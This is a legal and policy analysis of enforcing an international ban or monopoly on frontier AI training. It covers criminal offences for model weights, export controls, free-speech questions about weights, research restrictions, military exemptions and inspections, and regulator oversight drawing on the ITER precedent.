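| Act | What the prosecutor must prove | Defences | Models released before the ban |
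|---|---|---|---|
| Making | The person knew that the training would probably exceed the limit | A licence; for a cloud provider, ignorance of the customer's purpose | No offence for past training; new training counts |
| Possessing | The person knew they had the file and knew, or deliberately avoided learning, that the model was forbidden | Authorised research; prompt deletion or report | Lawful to keep and run if on a published list |
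| Hosting | The company knew that a particular file was forbidden and left it available | Prompt removal; automatic temporary copies | Lawful if on the list |
| Distributing | The person knowingly gave others access to a model they knew was forbidden | Delivery to the authority or an authorised laboratory | Lawful if on the list and unmodified |

The training ban would already cover most cases of making a forbidden model. The difficult cases involve turning a forbidden model into another model. Someone who compresses the weights has in effect made a copy. In distillation, however, a developer asks one model a huge number of questions and trains a second model on the answers, which may take far less than 10^24 FLOP. The statute could forbid the second model too if its maker knew that the first was illegal.

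To convict someone of possessing forbidden weights, American courts would probably require proof that the person knew what the file contained. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), prosecutors charged a man with possessing an unregistered machine gun because his rifle could fire automatically. The Supreme Court held that they had to prove he knew it could. A national authority could make such knowledge easier to prove by publishing the hash of each forbidden model's file. Anyone who kept a matching file after a warning could hardly plead ignorance. But altering a single weight changes the hash, so publishing hashes would mainly help against people who hadn't tried to disguise their copies.

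Researchers who test dangerous models would need permission to hold them. A security company might also find stolen weights on a customer's server by accident. American law on child abuse images has a useful defence for accidental possession. It protects someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without letting anyone else see them.

Older models need an explicit exemption. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Both are free to download, so a plain ban on possessing models above the limit would criminalize everyone who has kept a copy. When Congress banned new machine guns for civilians in 1986, it let owners keep the ones they already held lawfully. An exemption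 for weights should list models by name, because a file's date is easy to fake.

Distribution deserves the heaviest penalty of the four offences, perhaps close to the 20 years that Sanders and Casar propose for building superintelligence. But the law should require proof that the person knew they were sharing. BitTorrent, a common way to share large files, normally uploads pieces of a file to other people while the user is still downloading it, so a student who wanted only a private copy could commit this offence without realising it.

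### Export rules and the British offence

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added model weights to its export-control list, under entry 4E091. The entry covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It did not cover published weights, or unpublished weights of models weaker than the best published one, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Training the imagined firm's model took a twentieth of the threshold. Even above the threshold, the entry restricted sending weights abroad, not holding them in the United States.

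In May 2025, the department told its staff not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and said it planned to rescind it. Many people believe the department withdrew the entry then, and the law firm Akin Gump titled its account *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. But the rule was still legally in effect in May 2026, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The law firm Pillsbury warns exporters that the government has five years to bring a case. A national authority should avoid leaving a weights offence in effect but unenforced, because people could not tell what was criminal.

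Senator Josh Hawley introduced a broader bill in January 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. It would ban importing AI technology from China or exporting it there, with criminal penalties taken from export-control law. Critics pointed out that downloading DeepSeek's weights could count as importing them. The bill depends on where a model comes from, so it would cover harmless Chinese models but not forbidden models trained in the United States. It lapses on 3 January 2027 unless Congress has passed it by then.

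Britain's offence on AI tools designed to produce images of child sexual abuse resembles a ban on holding or sharing model weights, because it covers possessing a tool as well as creating or distributing one. The government included it in the Crime and Policing Bill in February 2025, with a maximum sentence of five years. That November, it proposed letting authorised AI developers and child-protection groups test models for this ability without risking prosecution. A law banning weights would need a similar exemption. However, the British offence excludes ordinary image generators that could be misused, because they weren't designed for that purpose, while a law enforcing a monopoly would have to ban general-purpose weights.

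China's commerce ministry published a draft list of 23 controlled AI technologies in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

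The American and Chinese export rules both exempt public models. This makes sense if the aim is to stay ahead of a rival, because there is no lead to protect once everyone has the weights. Neither exemption would suit a monopoly, which has to treat publishing a forbidden model as the worst violation.

### Companies that host the files

Most people get published weights from a few large websites, the best known being Hugging Face. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act protects these hosts from liability for users' illegal files as long as they do not know about the files, or they remove them promptly once they do. Content is illegal if it breaks EU law or the law of a member country, so if Ireland banned certain weights, a host that knew it had them would have to remove them promptly in Ireland to keep this protection.

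A complaint gives the host knowledge only if a careful company could recognise the illegality without detailed legal research. A match with an official list of hashes would probably qualify, but an anonymous claim that a model had used 2 × 10^24 FLOP would not. EU governments cannot make hosts monitor everything they store, but in 2019 the Court of Justice allowed a national court to order Facebook to remove identical copies of an illegal post. A court could presumably make a similar order for a particular set of weights.

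In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users upload. This protection does not apply to federal crimes, so Congress could make it a crime to knowingly host forbidden weights. A similar state law would probably fail.

The Constitution would limit how strict Congress could be. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Los Angeles bookseller for stocking an obscene book, because the law allowed conviction even if the seller did not know what the book contained. As Barthold (2026) explains in *AI + 1A*, the Court reasoned that a bookseller responsible for every page will sell fewer books, including lawful ones. A website facing prosecution over any forbidden file might similarly delete every large model it held. Congress could avoid this by copying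 the notice system in copyright law, under which a host that removes a file after a complaint is generally not liable and the uploader can object. The right to object matters because companies might report their rivals' lawful models.

Laws on AI often assume that one company controls a product after its release. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes how open-source developers persuaded California lawmakers to change bills that did not fit the way these developers work. Since nobody can recall published weights, any duty to remove an older model should cover only the copies its developer still controls.

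### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech, so an American defendant would argue that publishing weights is speech. If judges agree, the result depends heavily on which test they use. Under *strict scrutiny*, which usually applies to laws aimed at particular ideas or topics, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Under *intermediate scrutiny*, which applies to laws that restrict speech without regard to its content, the government must show only that the law is substantially related to an important interest.

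The leading cases concern encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules required a licence to publish it, and the State Department refused one for both the program and the paper describing it. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Bernstein in 1999, comparing source code, the text programmers write, to the equations mathematicians use to express ideas. The panel expressly left open whether object code, the ones and zeros a machine runs, has the same protection. The full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the case ended before the court could decide it.

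In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that encryption source code is protected speech, but that judges should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs. It accepted that the code was partly speech but found that the order targeted what the program did.

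Mark and Scher conclude from these cases that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train models, but not the weights, because people write, read and discuss algorithms, while weights are instructions to a machine, closer to object code. Rozenshtein (2024) makes much the same argument in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, since even a skilled engineer cannot read a list of billions of numbers. Rozenshtein also borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, who observed that the best way to explain a padlock may be to hand someone the padlock. Almost everything would count as speech if that were enough to make a padlock speech.

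*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) nearly reverses this ranking. Paradis argues that most algorithms get weaker protection because they are instructions for doing something, whereas a language model's weights are data that encode a large collection of human speech chosen by its developers. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC's. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a curated compilation of other people's speech as expression. Paradis adds that digital photographs are clearly protected even though nobody can read their raw data.

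The comparison with a photograph is a good answer to the claim that weights cannot be speech because people can't read them. But decoding a photograph produces a picture that someone took, while a model produces answers that nobody has composed. Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, stresses that developers design these systems to output essentially anything, including things neither the developer nor the user has thought of. This makes the comparison with an edited collection rather weak, though a model trained to argue for one political party would be a harder case.

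Paradis's second step, from speech to strict scrutiny, seems weaker. Paradis compares a limit on a model's size to a law on the resolution of images. A ban on weights trained with more than 10^24 FLOP would apply regardless of what the model said, and courts usually give such laws intermediate scrutiny. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court applied that test and upheld a law that forced the app's Chinese owner to sell it or have it shut down in the United States. A ban on models that can explain how to make a biological weapon would be more vulnerable to challenge because it depends on content.

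A ban on sharing weights might survive even strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court let the government stop an American group from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to organisations on the official terrorist list, without requiring proof that an attack was near.

European courts would probably spend less time on whether weights are speech. The European Convention on Human Rights lets governments restrict expression for public safety if the restriction is necessary and proportionate, so the dispute would mostly be about how dangerous the models were.

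### The right to use a model

A person who kept a forbidden model at home might invoke the constitutional right to receive information and ideas. The US Supreme Court affirmed that right in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), when it overturned a conviction for possessing obscene films at home. Barthold argues that the same right covers answers from a language model, regardless of who or what composed them.

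Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, reply that a model has no intentions, so its output is not speech and its users have no speech right to receive it. Mark and Scher think courts will probably protect text that people use a model to write, because writing with a model resembles other ways people express themselves. That seems the more likely outcome, but it doesn't give everyone a right to every model. Rozenshtein accepts that restrictions on weights might violate users' rights if they prevented people from using AI, but notes that most people use models through the cloud and never need the weights. Under a monopoly, this argument would depend on whether the exclusive developer let the public use its models.

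*Stanley* is also narrower than its language suggests. The Court said it was not questioning laws against possessing guns, drugs or stolen goods, and it expressed no view on laws against possessing defence secrets. In 1990 it allowed states to punish private possession of child abuse images. A ban on possessing forbidden weights would therefore probably survive. However, a conviction for privately running a language model would be a riskier test case than one for posting the model online.

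### Licences and current lawsuits

When officials must approve speech in advance, courts look for clear criteria, quick decisions, access to a judge and a duty on the government to justify refusals. Mark and Scher believe that a licensing system for AI models could meet these conditions. They are more doubtful about prohibitions, which a court might treat as censorship if it decided that models were speech. A monopoly is close to a prohibition for everyone except one developer, so their generally favourable view of licensing offers only limited support for a monopoly.

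Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building the safeguards into any licensing law regardless. This advice also makes sense for a monopoly, because a quick hearing on whether a particular file is on the forbidden list would be little work for the authority and might keep the statute from being struck down if a court later sided with Paradis.

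No recent case has resolved the question. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a suit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, writing that the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. The parties later settled. In June 2026 Legion, a legal technology company, asked a court in Washington to cancel the order that had shut down Anthropic's newest models (The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026)). It argued, among other things, that the models are "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from emergency sanctions, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The government lifted the order a week later, so the court may never reach that argument. Legion also wanted access to a service, not possession of the weights.

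In August 2026, a federal judge in California found that the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in retaliation for the company's public criticism, and that no credible threat supported the label (Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*). A court might be similarly suspicious of an authority that put only its critics' models on the forbidden list.

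### The ban on research in Article VIII

Article VIII of the MIRI draft forbids copying weights and also restricts research on training methods that would bring superintelligence closer or greatly reduce the computing it needs, on ways to train outside monitored sites, and on better AI chips. A division of the treaty's technical body would classify this research as controlled or prohibited. Members must not assist prohibited research, including by hosting, teaching or publishing it. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal if it does not advance general abilities.

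Under Article VIII, a professor who published a method that cut training costs by two-thirds could face punishment. The paper is speech, and the law would restrict it because of the ideas it contains. If officials tried to stop publication, they would have to meet the strictest test in First Amendment law. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. Mark and Scher read that case as requiring that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

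The closest precedent for Article VIII is nuclear secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted all data on making atomic weapons and producing fissionable material until officials released it. The rule covers even ideas that private citizens work out for themselves, so lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1979 the government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge blocked publication in *United States v. The Progressive*, reasoning that a nuclear war could end everything, including free speech. While the magazine was appealing, a newspaper published a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. No higher court has decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

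The judge in *The Progressive* knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, but Mark and Scher point out that AI's destructive power has not been comparably demonstrated, and courts may not accept a predicted catastrophe instead. A paper on efficient training is also several steps from any disaster, since somebody would have to use the method, obtain the chips and lose control of the resulting model. Prosecuting someone after publication would avoid the rule against advance censorship, but a trial can reveal more of the secret. Mark and Scher note that agencies often discipline leakers instead of prosecuting them.

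A monopoly might need less secrecy law than a worldwide halt, because the most sensitive research would take place inside the exclusive developer, whose staff could sign confidentiality agreements. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer hand over the profits of a book because he had broken a promise to submit it for review. Governments could also stop funding prohibited research. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with restrictions on publication and funding, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, while about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. A contract with the developer would not bind most of those attendees.

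Congress should put the weights offences and any research ban in separate parts of the statute and state that each remains in force if a court strikes down the other. Otherwise, a professor's successful challenge to the research ban might also invalidate the weights offences and let a company that had published a forbidden model escape punishment.

### After a file is public

In February 2023 Meta began sharing a model called LLaMA with selected researchers. About a week later someone posted the weights for anyone to download. Meta asked for them to be removed, but people kept copying them. The *Progressive* case ended similarly, because one publisher was under an injunction when another printed the information.

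In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) notes that users of published weights can often easily remove a model's safeguards. Hedlin also cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open models trail the best closed ones in hacking ability by only four to seven months. If a ban exempted every model already public, people could therefore keep using models close to the previous year's frontier. Most of the best open models are Chinese, so an offence that China did not adopt would do little to stop new releases.

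The criminal law could still affect businesses after a forbidden file becomes public. Banks, hospitals and software companies would not build products on a model that could send their directors to prison, and large cloud providers would refuse to run it. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that companies providing access to models are often best placed to detect and stop abuse. Serving a model to millions of people takes far more than 16 chips, so the authority could look for such services in registered data centres. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) concludes that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

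A criminal gang with one eight-chip server would be largely beyond the reach of police. They might find its copy of the model while investigating something else, and the possession offence would then let them charge the gang and destroy the file. Raiding thousands of hobbyists would use up police time and public support without removing the model from circulation.

Suppose an engineer at the imagined firm uploads the partly trained model at midnight on day 20. If the authority has overnight staff and can send binding notices, it might get the file off the main websites by morning. Because each copy takes under an hour, several hundred people could already have it by then, some of them in countries that ignore the notices. The authority has a better chance of preventing the upload than of stopping its spread. It can require the firm to limit and record who can copy its weights, and reward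 colleagues who report a plan to leak them.

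## Exemptions for governments and armed forces

Prison terms for leaking weights would do little to stop an army from training its own frontier model. A defence ministry could buy 4,000 H100s and run the imagined firm's code for the same 36 days. Whether that broke the treaty would depend on how its rules applied to governments. Existing laws either ban an activity for everyone, ban it only for private actors, or ban it with an exception for defence.

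### Bans on everyone and bans on private actors

The Chemical Weapons Convention binds governments first. Under Article I, each member undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, hold or use chemical weapons, and Article VII then requires members to police private citizens. The ban also covers armies. OPCW inspectors monitored the US Army's destruction of its stockpile, which it finished in Kentucky in July 2023.

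Even this ban has exceptions, including one for law enforcement. In October 2002, Russian forces pumped an opioid gas into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding about 800 people, and more than 100 hostages died. Governments argued for years over whether the law enforcement exception covered such gases, until the members decided in 2021, over Russia's objection, that it did not. An AI treaty with an exception for something as vague as "defensive research" could lead to similar arguments.

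Resolution 1540 covers only those who act without a state's lawful authority. If an AI ban had the same limit, a firm could escape it simply by signing a contract with its defence ministry.

MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is closer to the chemical weapons ban. In Article IV, each government promises not to conduct or permit training above the limits. The draft's list of possible exemptions includes no military work. For smaller runs that need approval, the Pentagon would have to submit its code and data like any company, and a Chinese inspector could refuse approval. It is hard to imagine the Pentagon agreeing to this for a model trained on spy-satellite images.

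### Defence exceptions in existing law

The Council of Europe's AI convention has two exceptions for national security and defence. Under Article 3(2), a country "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that they respect international law and democratic institutions. Article 3(4) puts "matters relating to national defence" outside the convention without any such condition. A defence ministry would prefer to rely on Article 3(4), which is about as broad as the AI Act's military exclusion. The convention also excludes most research on systems that are not yet available for use, so it would hardly apply to training even in a civilian laboratory.

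Under Article 84 of the Euratom treaty, inspectors check nuclear material "intended to meet defence requirements" like any other material until it is being specially processed for that purpose. They may not follow it during that processing, or in a military establishment afterwards. The Court of Justice widened this exemption in 2005, after the European Commission sued Britain for withholding its plans for radioactive waste from Jason, a small naval training reactor in Greenwich. The Court ruled that the treaty as a whole does not apply to military uses, although no article says so in general terms. If the drafters of an AI treaty want it to cover armed forces, they should therefore say so explicitly.

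The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept military work inside the monopoly. The Atomic Energy Commission could make bombs only with the President's consent, renewed at least once a year. The armed forces received weapons, or permission to make them, only if the President ordered it. Civilian officials held all the bombs' nuclear cores until April 1951, when President Truman transferred nine to the Air Force.

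This arrangement suited a commission that served one president, but an exclusive AI developer would serve many governments, some of them rivals, and could hardly build a targeting system for one to use against another.

### Nuclear fuel for submarines

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars most of its members from having nuclear weapons but not nuclear-powered submarines. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, checks these countries' nuclear material under standard safeguards agreements. Article 14 of these agreements lets a country withdraw material from inspection for a military use that the treaty allows.

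A country that withdraws nuclear material from inspection for military use must promise not to make weapons from it, and must keep the IAEA informed of the material's total quantity and composition. The country and the IAEA must also agree on when inspections stop, and inspections must resume once the material returns to peaceful use. The IAEA's consent covers only matters such as timing and reporting. The agency has no right to approve the military activity or to learn secret information about it.

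Critics worry about the clause because American and British submarines run on uranium enriched enough for bombs. Canada considered using the clause in the 1980s but cancelled its submarine programme. Australia, which plans to have eight nuclear-powered submarines, may be the first country to complete an arrangement under it.

Australia told the IAEA of its plans in September 2021 and has been fairly open since then. The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) records that Australia sent preliminary designs for its new facilities in March 2023. Two months later, inspectors checked the planned construction site and visited a naval base. They have also taken environmental samples and studied satellite images. The two sides were still discussing how to protect classified information and when inspections would resume. The talks had not finished by June 2026, nearly five years after they began,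 according to the Australian Embassy in Vienna.

The delay has done little harm, partly because Britain and the United States cannot send Australia any nuclear material until the arrangement is in place. Australia therefore has a good reason to finish the talks. A country that already owned its AI chips, however, could keep using them while it negotiated.

China has repeatedly objected to the AUKUS submarine plan. The three partners answer in the UK government's *Nuclear safeguards AUKUS statement to the IAEA Board of Governors* (2025) that the NPT's drafters foresaw naval propulsion, and that the IAEA will still be able to meet its technical objectives throughout the submarines' lives. In the EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda Item 11*, the EU asked for full consideration of the risk that nuclear weapons could spread, while noting Australia's promise not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent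 fuel.

The partners are right that the clause is lawful, but less trusted governments can use it too. In 2018, Iran told the IAEA that it also planned to build naval reactors.

South Korea began the same process in September 2026. It plans to launch its first nuclear submarine in the mid-2030s, fuelled by uranium enriched to below 20 per cent, according to The Korea Herald's *IAEA chief welcomes S. Korea's nonproliferation commitment amid nuclear submarine plans* (2026). China objected at the IAEA's November board meeting, and the US State Department replied that the agency has authority to negotiate safeguards, according to Alaska Native News' *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* (2026).

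The fuel's low enrichment is probably better protection than any promise, because South Korea would have to enrich it much further to make a practical bomb. The closest AI equivalent would be to allow armies only chips or networks poorly suited to large training runs.

Other parts of the submarine arrangement would not work for AI. Inspectors can measure a reactor's fuel before it goes into a submarine and after it comes out. They could not check computing time the same way, because it is used up, and an army could copy a model's weights before inspectors returned.

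| Text | Private actors | Armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Banned through national law | Banned, with exceptions such as protective research |
| Resolution 1540 | Banned through national law | Not covered |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Each country must address the risks | Defence is outside the convention |
| Euratom safeguards | Covered | Defence material leaves inspection during or after special processing |
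| US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 | Banned without the Commission's permission | Weapons only on the President's orders |
| Standard IAEA safeguards agreement | Covered | Submarine fuel can leave inspection under an agreed arrangement |
| MIRI draft | Banned above 10^24 FLOP | Banned above 10^24 FLOP, with lighter inspections possible |

### Whether the government is a "person"

Even if a treaty bound the Pentagon, the United States would still need a statute that also bound it. If Congress wrote that "no person" may train an AI model using more than 10^24 FLOP, the law might not cover the Pentagon, because American courts presume that "person" does not include the government.

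In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), a former lawyer for Vermont's environmental agency accused it of overstating its employees' hours on federally funded projects. The law allowed private lawsuits against "any person" who made false claims, but the Supreme Court held that a state was not a person under it. In *Return Mail, Inc. v. United States Postal Service* (2019), the Court applied the same presumption, that "person" does not include the government, to a federal agency. The Postal Service wanted to challenge a company's patent through a procedure open to any "person" except the patent's owner. The justices ruled six to three that it could not.

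A statute's wording or purpose can overcome the presumption that it doesn't bind the government. In *Nardone v. United States* (1937), the Court held that a ban on any "person" intercepting and disclosing telephone messages applied to federal agents too. It reasoned that the presumption mainly protects established government powers. The Pentagon's lawyers would argue that developing weapons is such a power.

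Congress can avoid a dispute over whether the law binds federal agencies by defining "person" to include them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 defined the term to include "the United States or any agency thereof", but not the Atomic Energy Commission. A law creating an AI monopoly needs almost the same definition, with an exception for the exclusive developer instead of the Commission.

It is unclear whether the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would bind the government. In their summary, Sanders and Casar write that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence, but mention neither federal agencies nor the armed forces. In ordinary English, "entity" includes a government department, but the penalties suggest that the sponsors had companies in mind, because no court could impose the corporate death penalty on the Army. By contrast, the official title of the U.S. Senate's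 *S. 4656* (2026), a bill on the secure and accountable use of military AI, names the Department of Defense. Sanders and Casar could settle the matter by adding "including any department, agency or armed force of the United States".

Enforcement would still be awkward, since federal prosecutors and generals both work for the President. Congress could instead forbid a named official to develop frontier AI or spend money on it. In 1993 it barred the Secretary of Energy from conducting research that could lead to a new nuclear weapon of less than five kilotons, and the ban lasted until Congress repealed it ten years later.

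Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 exempts the Crown from prosecution, but it lets courts declare the Crown's conduct unlawful and imprison individual officials.

### Inspections at secret sites

Under Article VII of the MIRI draft, sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security during visits. Scher and colleagues expect some armies and intelligence agencies to want no monitoring at all. Some of these agencies' data centres may exceed 16 H100-equivalents even though their work has nothing to do with AI. But different rules for different sites might weaken the agreement if members thought them unfair. Brazil, for example, might ask why a Brazilian university had to accept foreign inspectors when a Chinese army base did not.

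The drafters' precedent is a 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. For up to thirteen years, inspectors could watch the gates of certain missile factories. They could weigh and sometimes x-ray any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile, but they could not enter the factory. Inspecting the gates worked because missiles had to leave through them, but it would miss a model's weights, which can be sent out over a cable or used just as well inside the facility.

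Inspectors could measure electricity, heat and network traffic from outside a data centre. As at civilian sites, they might be able to tell from these readings that a model was being trained, but not how large the training run would become.

If the readings looked suspicious, another country could ask for a challenge inspection. The draft allows up to 20 a year in each country, by inspectors whom both sides approve. However, each inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own bases. An American President might also be able to refuse one under domestic law, as with chemical weapons inspections. Other countries would therefore depend largely on their own spies and satellites to monitor the two countries that matter most.

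### American and Chinese statements in November 2026

President Trump and Xi Jinping discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (quoted in Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the understanding as being about major military strikes and adds that neither government has explained how it will work.

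China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no mention of the agreement on military decisions in any written statement released after the talks.

This understanding would not limit training, because a general could comply by personally approving every strike that a forbidden model recommended. But it suggests that both governments expect their forces to keep using AI, which makes a total ban on military AI unlikely but does not rule out a ban on military training of frontier models.

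### Whether an exemption defeats the monopoly

Suppose American satellites find a new 10-megawatt data centre on a Chinese army base. Under a ban without exemptions, American officials would only have to find out whether frontier training was happening there. If defence work were exempt, they would also have to find out what the model was for. That may be impossible, since a general model for military planning needs the same chips, code and data as a commercial one. China could call any project defensive, and the United States would probably start its own. The ban would then stop companies from racing to build frontier AI, while governments continued with more money and more secrecy.

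The usual argument for an exemption is that no major power would join without one. Past treaties give this some support. The NPT let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, and governments insisted on defence exceptions in the Euratom treaty and the Council of Europe's AI convention. The United States, Russia and China did accept the ban on chemical weapons, but all three had nuclear weapons and could manage without chemical ones. They would probably find frontier AI much harder to give up.

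Governments may also break a treaty they have signed if there are no inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention covered governments but had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly built a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

The argument against a general exemption seems stronger, because a treaty that left the two largest armies free to train frontier models would fail at its main purpose. Governments probably would not accept a treaty without such an exemption today. That could change if they came to believe that nobody could control the most powerful models, since a model that might act against the army using it would have little military value.

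### Partial exemptions

Governments could let armies run AI models in secret but not train models above the limit. Before an army moved secrets into a new data centre, inspectors could check that the links between its chips were too slow for large training runs, much as the IAEA checked Australia's site before construction. They could then seal the network equipment and leave a power meter outside. This looks like the most promising compromise, because inspectors would not need to see what the army asked its models. But the army would have to get its models elsewhere, and might not trust a foreign supplier.

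A fixed allowance of secret computing would be simpler but less useful. At the chip speeds in the MIRI draft, only about 32 H100s could run all year without passing the limit of 10^24 FLOP, which is too few for most armies. An allowance of 1,000 chips would permit about 3 × 10^25 FLOP a year, thirty times the limit.

Letting an army keep a secret cluster of 100 H100s for adapting existing models might be a reasonable compromise. The cluster could do 10^23 FLOP of further training in 12 days but would need 117 days to reach the limit of 10^24. Inspectors who came every 90 days would therefore arrive before a new run crossed the limit. They would have to make sure the army did not hide a half-trained model and resume training after they left, which would be difficult.

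Members could also ask the exclusive developer to do defence work that helps all of them equally, such as finding and fixing flaws in the software that runs power grids. Even this could cause disputes, because a country that learned of a flaw before its rivals had fixed it could use the flaw to attack them. The developer would therefore have to tell every member about each flaw at the same time.

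## National regulators and the models the developer releases

Most people would use the exclusive developer's models through hospitals, banks and apps, which national regulators already supervise. A health regulator that found one of these uses dangerous would have to act against a body that its own government partly owns and that a treaty probably protects from lawsuits. French officials have worked under similar conditions for years with ITER, an international fusion reactor.

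### ITER and the French nuclear regulator

ITER, an experimental nuclear fusion reactor under construction in southern France, belongs to an international organisation whose members are China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom. The founding treaty, published with the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), gives the organisation immunity in its members' territory. But Article 14 requires it to observe French law on nuclear safety, radiation, licensing, working conditions, the environment and protection against sabotage, and under Article 12 its immunities do not reduce this duty.

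France therefore licenses the ITER Organization as it would any nuclear operator. According to Grammatico-Vidal's *The International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor (ITER) International Organisation*, it is the first international organisation to run a nuclear installation in France. The duty written into the treaty was not quite enough, because the organisation's premises are inviolable and inspectors need its consent to enter. The two sides did not sign a protocol on access for labour inspectors until January 2009, more than two years after the treaty.

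In 2013, the nuclear regulator ASN (ASNR since a merger in 2025) set several "hold points" at which ITER must stop until the regulator accepts its safety evidence. ITER applied to pass the third in February 2021. The regulator refused in January 2022, which stopped ITER from welding together the first two sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will contain the fusion reaction. Officials wanted better evidence that the concrete slab under the building could bear the weight and that the shielding would protect people from radiation. They also asked how the welders would join sections whose dimensions were slightly off.

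The halt was limited in scope. A month later, Perrier (2022) wrote for ITER in *Tokamak assembly hold point* that the halt had not yet affected the assembly schedule. ITER lowered the first section into place that May, but later found corrosion cracks in cooling pipes and removed the section for repair in 2023. ASN reported that its 2022 inspections had revealed a lack of safety culture in the handling of some manufacturing faults.

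*Progress of ITER and its importance for fusion development* (Barabaschi, 2025) reports that assembly of the core restarted in September 2024. Barabaschi, who runs ITER, lists renewed trust with the regulator among the reforms that made this possible. Three of the vessel's nine sections were in place by the end of 2025, but ASNR had still not authorised the welding and expected ITER to apply again in 2026.

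It is hard to tell how much the regulator delayed the project, since ITER would have had to repair the faults anyway. The case matters for AI because a French office refused permission to a body that the American, Chinese and Russian governments jointly own, and those governments tolerated the refusal. In June 2026 the members praised their dealings with the regulator, according to the ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council Meeting* (2026).

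The regulator has also made concessions. In April 2026 it exempted ITER's vacuum vessel from pressure-equipment rules better suited to ordinary reactors, but kept its oversight of the design (Nuclear News, *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation*, 2026). In 2024 it accepted that ITER could prove its safety in stages, using what it learned in one phase to justify the next. ASN warned that ITER might build a machine and then be unable to show that the later phases were safe. An AI regulator could use the same method, allowing a developer to release a model to a few hospitals before the general public. The developer would likewise risk paying for a model it could never fully release.

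ITER is a weaker precedent for the countries that would only use the models. Article 14 applies the law of the host state, France, because an accident would mostly harm people there. If an AI treaty copied this article and put the laboratory in Singapore, Singapore's regulators would have power over the laboratory, but Brazil's regulators would gain no power over a model used in Brazilian hospitals. The article also leaves out consumer protection and personal data. An AI treaty would need to require the developer to follow the law of every member state where it offers a model, and to specify which fields of law this covers.

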